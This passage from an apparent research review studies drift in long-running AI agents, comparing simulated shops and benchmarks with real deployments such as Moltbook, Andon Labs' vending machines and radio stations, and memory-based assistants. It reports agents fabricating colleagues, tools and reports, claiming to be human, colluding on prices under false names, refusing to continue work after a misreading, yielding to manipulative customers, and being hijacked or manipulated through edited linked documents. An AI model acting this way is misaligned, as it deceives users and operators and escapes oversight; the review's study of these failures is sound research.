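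These results are evidence of drift in a closed laboratory system. They don't show that isolation caused the drift, because the experiment had no comparison group in which people corrected the agents. The model was also already giving quite harmful replies under attack at the start, when its score was 3.6.

Unlike this experiment, Moltbook was never a closed system. Its agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used this rhythm to look for human involvement. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.1. One with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 18 hours scores about 1.5, which suggests somebody is prompting it by hand.

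Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, while 54.8% scored above 1 and looked human-influenced. Li traced six viral phenomena to their origins and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments.

An irregular rhythm can have other causes, such as unreliable hosting, and Li found no link between an agent's timing and signs of human involvement in what it wrote. A shutdown of Moltbook gives better evidence that irregular timing reflects human involvement. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and every agent lost its login and needed a person to reconnect it. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were paying closer attention to those agents.

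Even apart from the human involvement, Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit Moltbook well. Their mathematics describes agents that retrain on their own output, but Moltbook doesn't retrain the models behind its agents. Their evidence from the site is a selection of threads, which show that agents agreed with something alarming but not that they had become more likely to do so. In one example, a bot posts the same bland compliment several times under a call to overthrow humanity. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of communication in a closed society, but it could as easily be the work of an ordinary spam bot.

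They also expect agents in a closed society to converge on shared beliefs. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little sign of this on Moltbook. The average content of posts soon stabilized, but individual agents remained diverse, no agent had lasting influence, and the group reached no stable consensus.

Moltbook was full of human input, so the closed-society experiment doesn't explain what happened there, and Moltbook can't refute the experiment's claim about isolation. The Village has been somewhat closer to isolation since human chat ended, although its staff still set goals and correct mistakes, and its agents read the web. Agents from several companies there talked Gemini out of a false claim, whereas Wang and colleagues describe agents going along with one another's errors. But the staff had asked the agents to help, so this isn't a clean counterexample either.

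### What a longer look at Moltbook can show

Many studies of Moltbook cover only its launch. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), for example, covers the first 12 days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 27 January to 6 October 2026, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than a factor of ten.

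Some patterns on Moltbook hardly changed. In every month from February to August, ten-hour-old posts attracted new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of one-hour-old posts. Other patterns from the launch didn't last, including the way comments were spread across posts. A compressed experiment that matched the first week could therefore have been wrong about Moltbook's sixth month.

The archives also have large gaps. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* that their software caught fewer than 10% of the posts on the busiest day, 9 February. The archive includes comments for only 23.8% of the posts that received any. De Marzo and colleagues captured almost everything at launch but only about 85% of new posts from June onward. They also removed about 10 million comments, half of those they had stored, because spam bots had flooded the posts.

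Departures can also be mistaken for drift. Li found that 75.4% of the agents that at first looked autonomous later disappeared from the data. If 80 careful agents and 20 spammers join a site and 60 of the careful ones leave, the share of spammers rises from 20% to 50%, although no agent has changed its behaviour. To avoid this error, researchers would have to follow the same agents throughout. Even then, they would not see the notes those agents kept or the new instructions their owners gave them.

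## Agents that run businesses, in simulation and in reality

Researchers would have to build a compressed experiment that resembles the AI Village before they could compare the two. For small shops, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has produced both a simulation and real deployments. In its simulation, from February 2025, an agent runs a vending machine for months. The company then put agents in charge of real machines, and later of a shop, a café and four radio stations. Because the simulation came first, its results can serve as a rough forecast of what the real agents would do, although it included no explicit predictions about them.

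### A vending machine in software

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to keep. The agent looks for wholesalers on the web, orders by email, sets prices and tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

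The customers are an equation. In outline, the daily sales of an item are

base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price)

where the elasticity says how strongly buyers react to price. Take an invented can of cola with base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −2. At $2.20 the price is 10% too high, so sales fall by 20% to 8 cans. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds some random noise. Customers of this kind react to prices, but they can't ask for a discount.

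A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually takes 5 to 10 hours. OpenAI's o3-mini got furthest, reaching 222 simulated days. If that run took ten hours, the simulation ran about 530 times faster than real time.

The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. GPT-4o sold 258 items on average and finished with $335, so an agent that sells nothing can score higher than one that trades badly.

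Most failures began when the agent tried to stock a delivery before it had arrived. The supplier's email gave an arrival date, and that morning the agent told its helper to fill the machine. The goods came later in the day, so the helper reported that they weren't there. The agent concluded that something had gone badly wrong, when it could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that a daily $2 charge was still leaving its account, and reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused every prompt to continue, with $476 of its $500 left. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. After a similar mistake about a delivery, o3-mini began writing its tool commands as ordinary text, which has no effect, and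 was unable to use a tool for about 1,300 messages. A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but hundreds of messages later it went back to its inbox, worked out that the goods had arrived and made some sales.

An agent that permanently stops managing its business has drifted, but this kind of drift is unusual because it often follows from a single misreading rather than building up slowly.

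### Whether lost memory explains the breakdowns

The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes. Backlund and Petersson asked whether the breakdowns reflect the trouble models have with long inputs. If so, agents should fail while the visible history is still growing. But for seven of the nine models, sales stopped, on average, after the visible history had reached its limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the history reached its limit and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits.

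That conclusion is too strong. Once an agent's memory is full, old messages start to drop out of its context, so failures caused by forgetting should come after that point, as most did. The low correlation also depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days although its memory took 111 days to fill. Without it, the correlation for the other eight models is about 0.81. Eight averages are too few to establish that forgetting caused the failures, though, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one, which is hard to explain by forgetting.

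The question matters because the real businesses also had memory problems. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, has run a café for Andon Labs since April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Once an order drops out of that window, Mona loses track of having placed it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind it of the attendance rules it had written.

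### Newer simulations

A second version of the simulation runs for a full year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the additions in *Vending-Bench 2*: suppliers who try to cheat, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Unsold stock no longer counts, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

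In a competitive form of the test, several agents run rival machines and can email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot). Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182. The agents began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

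Epoch AI also mentions that the second version draws on lessons from real deployments. This improves the simulation but makes it a weaker test of whether simulated behavior matches real behavior. For example, if an agent in the new version gives in to a customer who wants a refund, the result matches reality partly because the designers had already seen real customers ask for refunds.

A different team has checked one part of such a simulation against real sales. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, built a network of 20 simulated machines from six months of records covering 99 real ones. They fitted the simulated customers to the earlier months and then compared them with eight later weeks on 67 machines, using the error

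Σ|v − v̂| / Σv

where v is a machine's real sales in a given week and v̂ the simulated figure. The simulation scored 0.473. A no-change baseline, which carried forward each machine's average from the previous four weeks, scored 0.561. So the simulated customers beat the baseline, by about 16%, on weeks that had played no part in building them.

The check covers how much people buy when prices stay at their usual level. Shi and colleagues themselves chose how customers react to price changes and did not validate that choice, although price is one of the main things an agent controls. They also did not compare the agents' behaviour with that of agents running real machines.

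Newer models were steadier in this simulation than the 2025 models were in Vending-Bench. Each of five models ran the network three times for 180 simulated days, and all 15 runs ended with more than the 40,000 yuan they started with. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan. The other four averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, less than the 211,000 earned by a simple program that follows fixed stock-control rules.

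The runs also show hints of decline over time. In 13 of the 15, assets grew more slowly from day 136 to day 165 than from day 16 to day 45. Shi and colleagues point out that the weather, holidays and stock levels also changed, so the agents may not have caused the slowdown. Some individual mistakes are easier to interpret. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, requested four impossible stock transfers on day 163, corrected itself, and made the same four requests on day 168.

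### A month in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

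The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes, which began when one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

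Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. One questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic employees when nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about its computer in the AI Village also came back after it had accepted a correction.

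On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named "Sarah". When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking supplier. That night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and it sent a series of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff.

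Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, also invented, at which security staff told it that someone had altered it, as a joke, to believe it was human. After that it returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. If the false note helped, an operator who removed every falsehood from the notes might have prolonged the episode. It lasted about a day, so it was a brief breakdown rather than drift.

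### New models, new tools and a manager

A second Anthropic report titled *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Claudius could now look up what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

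Andon Labs also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each costing the shop the full price of an item. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Someone tracking only discounts would have concluded that the agents had become much stricter, when a good part of their generosity had shifted to refunds and store credits. A drift experiment can mislead in the same way if it counts only one form of a habit.

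Anthropic thinks the business may have improved despite its manager, and gives more credit to a rule requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Some of the improvement also came from the customers, who were staff and had grown tired of pressing for deals. Because the model, tools, instructions and customers all changed over the same months, the profit curve can't show how any one agent changed with use.

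Claudius was still easy to fool. During a vote to name the manager, an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion, and it ended up announcing that a member of staff called Mihir was the new chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system in their own newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated their machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

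### Seven machines

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven real machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, with more than 500 users, six models and total sales above $14,000. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes all the agents as very sycophantic. One launched a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

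Some agents invented things to satisfy a customer. An agent using GPT-5 described a tool it didn't have for filling Amazon shopping carts, and when staff challenged it, it gave the tool's name and settings. Another agent, using OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, made up four members of a pricing team and later a safety inspection report.

The finding closest to drift is that the agents' language became more and more grandiose as they talked to themselves or to one another, and the effect seemed to grow with time. In an extreme case, the manager agent described unpaid refunds as a "nuclear payment" apocalypse and filled its records with meaningless tasks in the same style. Andon Labs gives examples but no rates, so the growth over time is an impression rather than a measurement.

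In a deployment with two shop agents and a manager, Andon Labs saw no shop agent overrule or sidestep the manager over several months, and found no attempts to gain power beyond what the business called for. Findings like these, where behavior stayed the same, can serve as control records.

The two reports partly describe the same agents, so they can't count as separate confirmations. The business in several of the safety report's examples is called Vendings and Stuff, which is also the name of Claudius's shop. Andon Labs' staff stepped in regularly, and customers at most sites tried to trick the agents several times a day.

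### The two halves side by side

The table compares the failures in the simulations with those in the real businesses.

| Where it appeared | Failure | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Acting on an event that never happened | Goods "delivered" before they arrived | A conversation with the nonexistent Sarah |
| Both | Runaway language | Claude 3.5 Haiku's one-second legal deadline | The "nuclear payment" crisis |
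| Both | Losing track of stock or orders | Kimi K3's 80 extra units | Mona's repeat orders at the café |
| Both | Prices set too low | GPT-4o mini sold many items for little gain | Metal cubes sold below cost |
| Simulation only | Giving up for good | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's closed business | No recorded case, but staff stepped in |
| Simulation only | Fixing prices with rivals | Agents in the competitive version | The office machines had no such rivals |
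| Reality only | Discounts and gifts under persuasion | Simulated buyers could not ask | Most of the office machines |
| Reality only | Inventing tools, colleagues or documents to please someone | No recorded case | The Amazon tool and the pricing team |
| Reality only | Believing an impostor | No impostors | A fake staff profile got MacBooks priced at $5 |
| Reality only | Claiming to be a person | No recorded case | The blue blazer |

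An empty cell in such a table is weak evidence because the reports present selected incidents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might also have claimed to wear a blazer if someone in the simulation had asked how it planned to deliver the goods.

The simulation and the real shops match poorly by the grades of agreement set out earlier. Vending-Bench agents mostly traded for a while and then stopped, whereas the first real shop kept trading at a loss, and its successor improved because people rebuilt it. Vending-Bench correctly suggested that an agent could handle each small task and still fail to run a shop reliably, but this concerns ability rather than change over time.

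Nobody can compare rankings or rates between the simulation and the real shop, because the shop used one model after another with different tools, and its first model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was not in the Vending-Bench paper. Nobody can compare timing either, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's simulated sales stopped after 102 days on average, and a real trial of one month would probably have ended before a similar breakdown.

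The causes of failure also look different. In the simulation, agents failed mainly because they misread deliveries. In the offices, they failed mainly because they gave in to customers' requests, which both companies trace to models' training as helpful assistants. The first simulation had no customers who bargained, joked, flattered or lied, so it understated how much an agent would give away. It also had no colleagues to tell the agent when a delivery would arrive, so it probably overstated how often an agent would collapse.

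The "nuclear payment" crisis supports the second point. It happened while customers were demanding refunds and Andon Labs' staff, who handle refunds by hand, had not replied for at least half an hour. The agent was briefly in the same position as a simulated one, with a problem it couldn't solve and nobody responding. Claudius and Seymour Cash also drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence" at night, when the office was empty. Compressed runs may therefore predict what agents do when left alone better than what they do among people.

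Silence can't be the whole explanation, because the Sarah episode got worse while a real employee was talking to the agent. Researchers could use a snapshot fork to test whether silence contributes. They would copy the manager agent as it was when the first refund request arrived, then run 20 copies in which a staff member answers within five minutes and 20 in which nobody does. If the runaway language appears mainly in the second group, operators could prevent much of it by replying quickly.

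Such comparisons are still needed with newer models. In November 2026 Andon Labs let Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra spent little on advertising and made no sales, but ranked first with an average loss of $89. One of the other models' businesses, a service for printing funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503 (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). Few human founders would turn a profit in 77 hours either, and the trial was far too short to reveal drift. But its ranking has the same problem as the Vending-Bench score, in that an agent that does almost nothing can finish ahead of one that trades.

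### Four radio stations

Andon Labs' Andon FM comes closer to a controlled comparison. Four models each ran an internet radio station around the clock with the same software, $20 and an instruction to develop a personality and make a profit. The agents bought songs, planned programmes, wrote and spoke the segments between songs, searched the web for news and managed their money. They ran for about six months before Andon Labs published its account in May 2026.

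The table draws on Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with ChatGPT's help that summarises Andon Labs' own posts, including a follow-up from 7 July. The last two columns cover the period after the public launch on 14 May.

| Station | Model | Character on air | Hours listened | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude | Preoccupied with ethics and politics, and once tried to stop broadcasting | 11,200 | $2,662 |
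| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini | Engaging, with bizarre recurring themes | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| OpenAIR | GPT | Restrained | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok and Roll Radio | Grok | Repeated itself in loops and got worse until Andon Labs paused it | 2,400 | $505 |

The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* gives the GPT station a vocabulary diversity of 35%, well above the other stations. This is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A 100-word segment with 60 different words scores 60%, and if the station broadcasts it twice, the 200 words score 30%. The ratio therefore falls with repetition, but it also falls as a text gets longer, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal length.

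The GPT station named real political figures or bodies 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations named them more than 100 times on several days. These figures describe lasting differences between stations, but only a weekly series for each station could show whether any station changed.

Such a series would also need a change log like the AI Village's. Shimabukuro identifies the models only as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, but each name covers successive versions that behave differently.

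The arrival of an audience would also belong in that log. For months the stations had broadcast to almost nobody and often fallen into repetitive patterns. After the launch, thousands of people tuned in, some of them to manipulate the hosts, and Andon Labs added a telephone line. A listener paid Grok one dollar, which it treated as a major sponsorship and mentioned 131 times. Listeners talked Gemini into switching languages, and it once played a Nazi marching song and then apologised. Claude began to greet particular listeners and grew warmer.

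The audience was small enough that one persistent caller could have noticeably affected a station's character. Claude's station drew 11,200 hours of listening over 54 days, an average of about nine listeners at a time.

The months before the launch would be among the easiest deployments to compress, because there were hardly any people to simulate. A station that broadcasts a spoken link every 15 minutes would need 17,280 links for 180 days. If each link took ten seconds to produce and the songs were left out, a laboratory could produce them all in 48 hours. It would need to supply the news for each simulated day, since Claude's interest in politics may well have depended on current events.

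Such a run could plausibly have predicted Grok's loops, which built on the station's own output, and GPT's restraint, which might have been clear within a few days. It would have been much less likely to predict Claude's attempt to stop broadcasting, which happened once and might not happen again in a second run. Predicting the marching song or the one-dollar sponsor would have required simulated listeners who tried to cause trouble.

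Even a perfect match would be modest evidence, because someone who paired the four characters with the four models at random would get all of them right 1 time in 24, and people who know these models could guess better than that. Each model ran only one station. As with Gemini's first crisis in the Village, researchers would need repeated compressed runs to learn whether Grok's decline was typical of Grok.

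## Assistants and companions that remember their users

Andon Labs' shops and radio stations were open to anyone, and the company published much of what happened there. A personal assistant or companion app collects notes about one person, often for months, and only that person and the company that runs the app can read their conversations. To compare a compressed experiment with such a system, researchers have to recruit users, run an agent themselves or persuade people to donate their chat histories.

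### Two weeks of real conversation

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link so far between laboratory tests and ordinary use. The researchers asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini in place of their usual one for two weeks. Each student had a single continuous conversation, and the model processed all of it again before every reply. On average, the students sent 90 queries on 10 different days, which produced about 34,400 tokens.

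The experimenters then used these histories to test five models for agreement sycophancy, meaning advice that is too agreeable or flattering. They took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing stories in which readers had decided that the poster did. They rewrote each story as a request that any student might make, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

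Each model answered without any context and with three kinds of context:

- Synthetic chats were unrelated machine-written conversations, as long as the student's own history.
- The student's history was the full two weeks of conversation.
- The memory profile was a set of notes distilled from that history, supplied with an instruction to personalise the answer.

The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without context, then the change in percentage points for each kind of context.

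| Model | No context | Synthetic chats | Student's history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No increase reported | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

The students' histories often had little effect beyond that of having any long text in context. For GPT-4.1 Mini, unrelated chats had as much effect as the student's own. *ContextEcho* found something similar with coding sessions.

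Memory profiles had a much larger effect on three of the models, but Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise could matter more than what the model knows about the user. Their experiment can't separate the two, because no condition combined that instruction with a neutral profile. Dabas and colleagues included such a control in their tests of tool settings.

The figures are also less precise than one would expect from 38 participants. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so each increase in the table strictly describes only the eight students who were neither. The differences between groups were not significant, so the increases may well hold for the other students. Llama 4 Scout produced nonsense when given 38% of the students' histories, which the experimenters left out.

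They also measured perspective sycophancy, which means slanting an explanation towards the user's views. Two models explained policies on ten US political topics, and the students rated how closely each answer matched their own politics on a four-point scale. The student's history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its answers scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing. A compressed experiment whose simulated users never mention politics would therefore probably miss this effect.

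### From two weeks to several months

Jain and colleagues expect models to mirror their users more strongly after longer use. Their data don't show this, because they compare a blank start with the end of two weeks, without measurements in between. The rise could be slow and steady, or most of it could come in the first few days. The tool-settings experiment by Dabas and colleagues gives some reason to expect an early jump, because they found that even a small share of biased memories could have nearly the full effect.

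The existing histories could help settle this. The experimenters built each memory profile by working through the conversation in chunks of 5,000 tokens, so an average history produces about seven versions of the profile. They could give a model each version in turn and test it on the same ten requests. If most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45-point rise has appeared by the second version, scores in a six-month record should stay flat from the first week on.

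At the students' pace, six months of use would produce about 450,000 tokens. A product would probably condense that much text rather than reread it, so the memory profiles are probably a better guide to how a real assistant would behave than the full histories. OpenAI has said that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. But commercial memory systems may work quite differently from the simple one in this study. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, also showed no significant change with either the histories or the profiles.

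### Agents that ran for about three weeks

Several teams ran persistent agents in early 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let 20 AI researchers try to break six agents that had their own email accounts and computers. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports on one agent that worked for one operator. In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how four of them used agents through smart glasses in daily life.

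| Study | Agents | Length | Treatment of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | 6 | Two weeks of testing | Described in selected incidents, with no rates |
| Brady | 1 | 23 days, 19 of them in operation | Drift detector built but not evaluated |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | 5 to 19 active days per user | Changes in use described, changes in the agent not measured |

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, the software behind most Moltbook agents. OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions, personality and long-term memory in text files that the agent can edit. *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), on the Agents of Chaos website, logs 707 edits that three of the agents made to these files over 22 days, including 71 to the main memory file. The agents made only 77 of the 707 edits in the sessions behind the paper's case studies. A study of drift should start with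 the agents' remaining activity, which produced the other 630.

The case studies mostly describe attacks. In one, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" and save a link to it in memory. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules to the document, and on one of these Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. This isn't drift, because the researcher changed the rules deliberately, but it exposes a gap in memory logs. Ash's memory held only the link, so the rules could change without any edit to its memory file. A snapshot fork of Ash would have to copy the linked document as well.

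The memory file could also fail to match the agent's behaviour. On 11 February an impostor took control of Ash and got it to call itself "Amber". Ash returned to its old name in a later session, but the log contains no rewrite of the main memory file from that session. An analyst who read only the saved copies of that file would conclude that Ash still called itself Amber.

Sessions are a poor unit of time in this record. Ash had 3 sessions totalling 4,838 turns on 1 February, and 48 sessions on 4 February. The team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, the day before the identity attack, so comparing Ash before and after the attack would mix any effects of the upgrade with those of the attack.

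*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026), a laboratory study of the same software, suggests what to look for in the ordinary edits. In one example, 24 rounds of routine talk about work gradually weakened an agent's habit of asking for confirmation. No single message caused this, but the agent ended up with saved defaults such as logging things on its own and volunteering next steps. To see whether this happens in real use, researchers could use ordinary owners' records to compare how often an agent asks before acting in its first and tenth weeks, and check whether its notes changed in between. The *Agents of Chaos* log is less suitable because its users were trying to cause failures.

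### A forgetting curve with a clock in it

Springdrift's records are better suited to a fork. The system adds new entries to its logs without altering old ones, so a researcher could reconstruct the agent's memory on any day. Over 23 days it produced 494 summaries of what the agent had done and about 24,000 entries with more detail.

To illustrate what the agent could do, Brady chose five episodes from 98 relevant summaries found by a keyword search of these records. In one, the agent noticed that messages from its helper agents could look like instructions from the operator. Hand-picked successes can't show whether the agent was getting better or worse. The operator also switched between seven models and adjusted the safety filters during the same weeks, so a trend in the logs would have several possible causes.

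Springdrift also has a feature that a compressed experiment could easily get wrong. The agent's confidence in a stored fact fades with time according to

c<sub>t</sub> = c<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

where c<sub>0</sub> is the initial confidence, t is the fact's age in days and h is the half-life, normally 30 days. After 23 days a fact keeps 59% of its initial confidence, and after 180 days less than 2%. If a laboratory ran six months of work in an afternoon without faking the dates, nearly every fact would still have full confidence at the end. When two facts conflict, the system keeps the one with the higher confidence, so the laboratory agent could hold on to old information that the deployed agent would have replaced.

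### When the use changes

The VisionClaw record covers 555 spoken requests on 55 days of use. At first the four users mostly asked about the weather, the news or products. Weeks later they asked for briefings that combined their calendar, email and notes. Liu and colleagues attribute the change to the growing store of personal data, which made the agent more useful and so encouraged more use.

That is a change in how people used the agent, and the users caused much of it by connecting new services. One of them imported years of records from Google, Facebook and other sources. The agent might still have drifted, for example by buying more things without checking first as its notes grew. Someone could test for this by counting in its logs, week by week, how often it confirmed a purchase before making it. With only four users, all co-authors of the paper, only a very large change would stand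 out.

Some studies deliberately remove the chance of drift. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week without letting them edit their personality files. This makes it easier to compare personalities, but the stability of those agents is weak evidence about agents that can edit their files.

Other studies use "drift" to mean short lapses within a single session. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with an assistant for older adults and labelled about 10% of the assistant's turns as drift. In several types of session, drift peaked about three quarters of the way through. These lapses could disappear when the next session starts. Detecting a lasting change would require following the same person across sessions and checking whether the rate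 of drift rises in the opening turns of later ones.

### How common is memory-induced tool drift?

The laboratory study by Dabas and colleagues is the clearest case of an experiment that needs field data. In its scenarios, an agent chose worse tool settings when its memories included irrelevant personal traits of the user. In one, the user likes to skim novels, so the agent sets the checks on a large merger of product catalogues to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". With such traits in memory, 38% to 83% of critical settings switched to a worse value than the agent chose without memories, far more than with neutral memories.

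Part of the effect came from wording that the memories shared with the tool's settings. The model that wrote the biased memories could see those settings, so a memory might contain a setting's exact wording, such as "quick". When the experimenters swapped memories between scenarios to remove such overlaps, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. Real memories are written without knowledge of future tools, so the effect should be smaller in ordinary use, and much smaller for some models.

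How often it happens depends on how many agents hold such memories, how often they use a tool with a suitable setting, and how often the memory then changes that setting. Dabas and colleagues provide partial evidence on tools. They scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. In tests, they induced drift in 84% of 50 flagged tools and 6% of 50 unflagged ones. If those rates held across the whole collection, drift could be induced in about 14% of the tools. But this estimate counts each tool once, regardless of how often agents use it.

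The evidence on memories comes from donated data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users. Of these, 52% held psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure in career decisions. That category also includes plans, wishes and beliefs, so we can't tell from the 52% figure how many memories record impatience or an extreme dislike of spending money. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the memories, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share among 7,051 memory updates. Most users therefore don't choose which of their traits an assistant will carry into later tasks.

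Incident reports confirm that related problems occur outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 incidents as accumulated drift, and in 43 of those the cause was something the agent had retained from earlier exchanges. Accumulated drift therefore makes up 8% of the incidents, but the share of agents that drift can't be calculated from this figure because the collection leaves out agents that caused no incident.

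To measure the real rate, researchers could take a random sample of tool calls from ordinary use and the agent's memory at the time of each one. People who hadn't seen the results would mark which memories were irrelevant to the task. The researchers would repeat each call several times with the real memory and several times with the irrelevant entries replaced by neutral ones, and count how often a critical setting got worse. If the problem affected 1 call in 500, they would need about 1,500 calls for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and many more to estimate the rate well. Comparing accounts after one month and after six would show whether the rate grows with use.

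### Companion apps: what the operator changed

Companion apps often have the longest relationships with individual users, and they provide clear examples of change that isn't drift. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play. Many users complained that a companion they had known for months had suddenly turned cold. The next month, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. A chart of affectionate messages would show a sharp fall and a partial recovery, both caused by the company's decisions rather than by drift.

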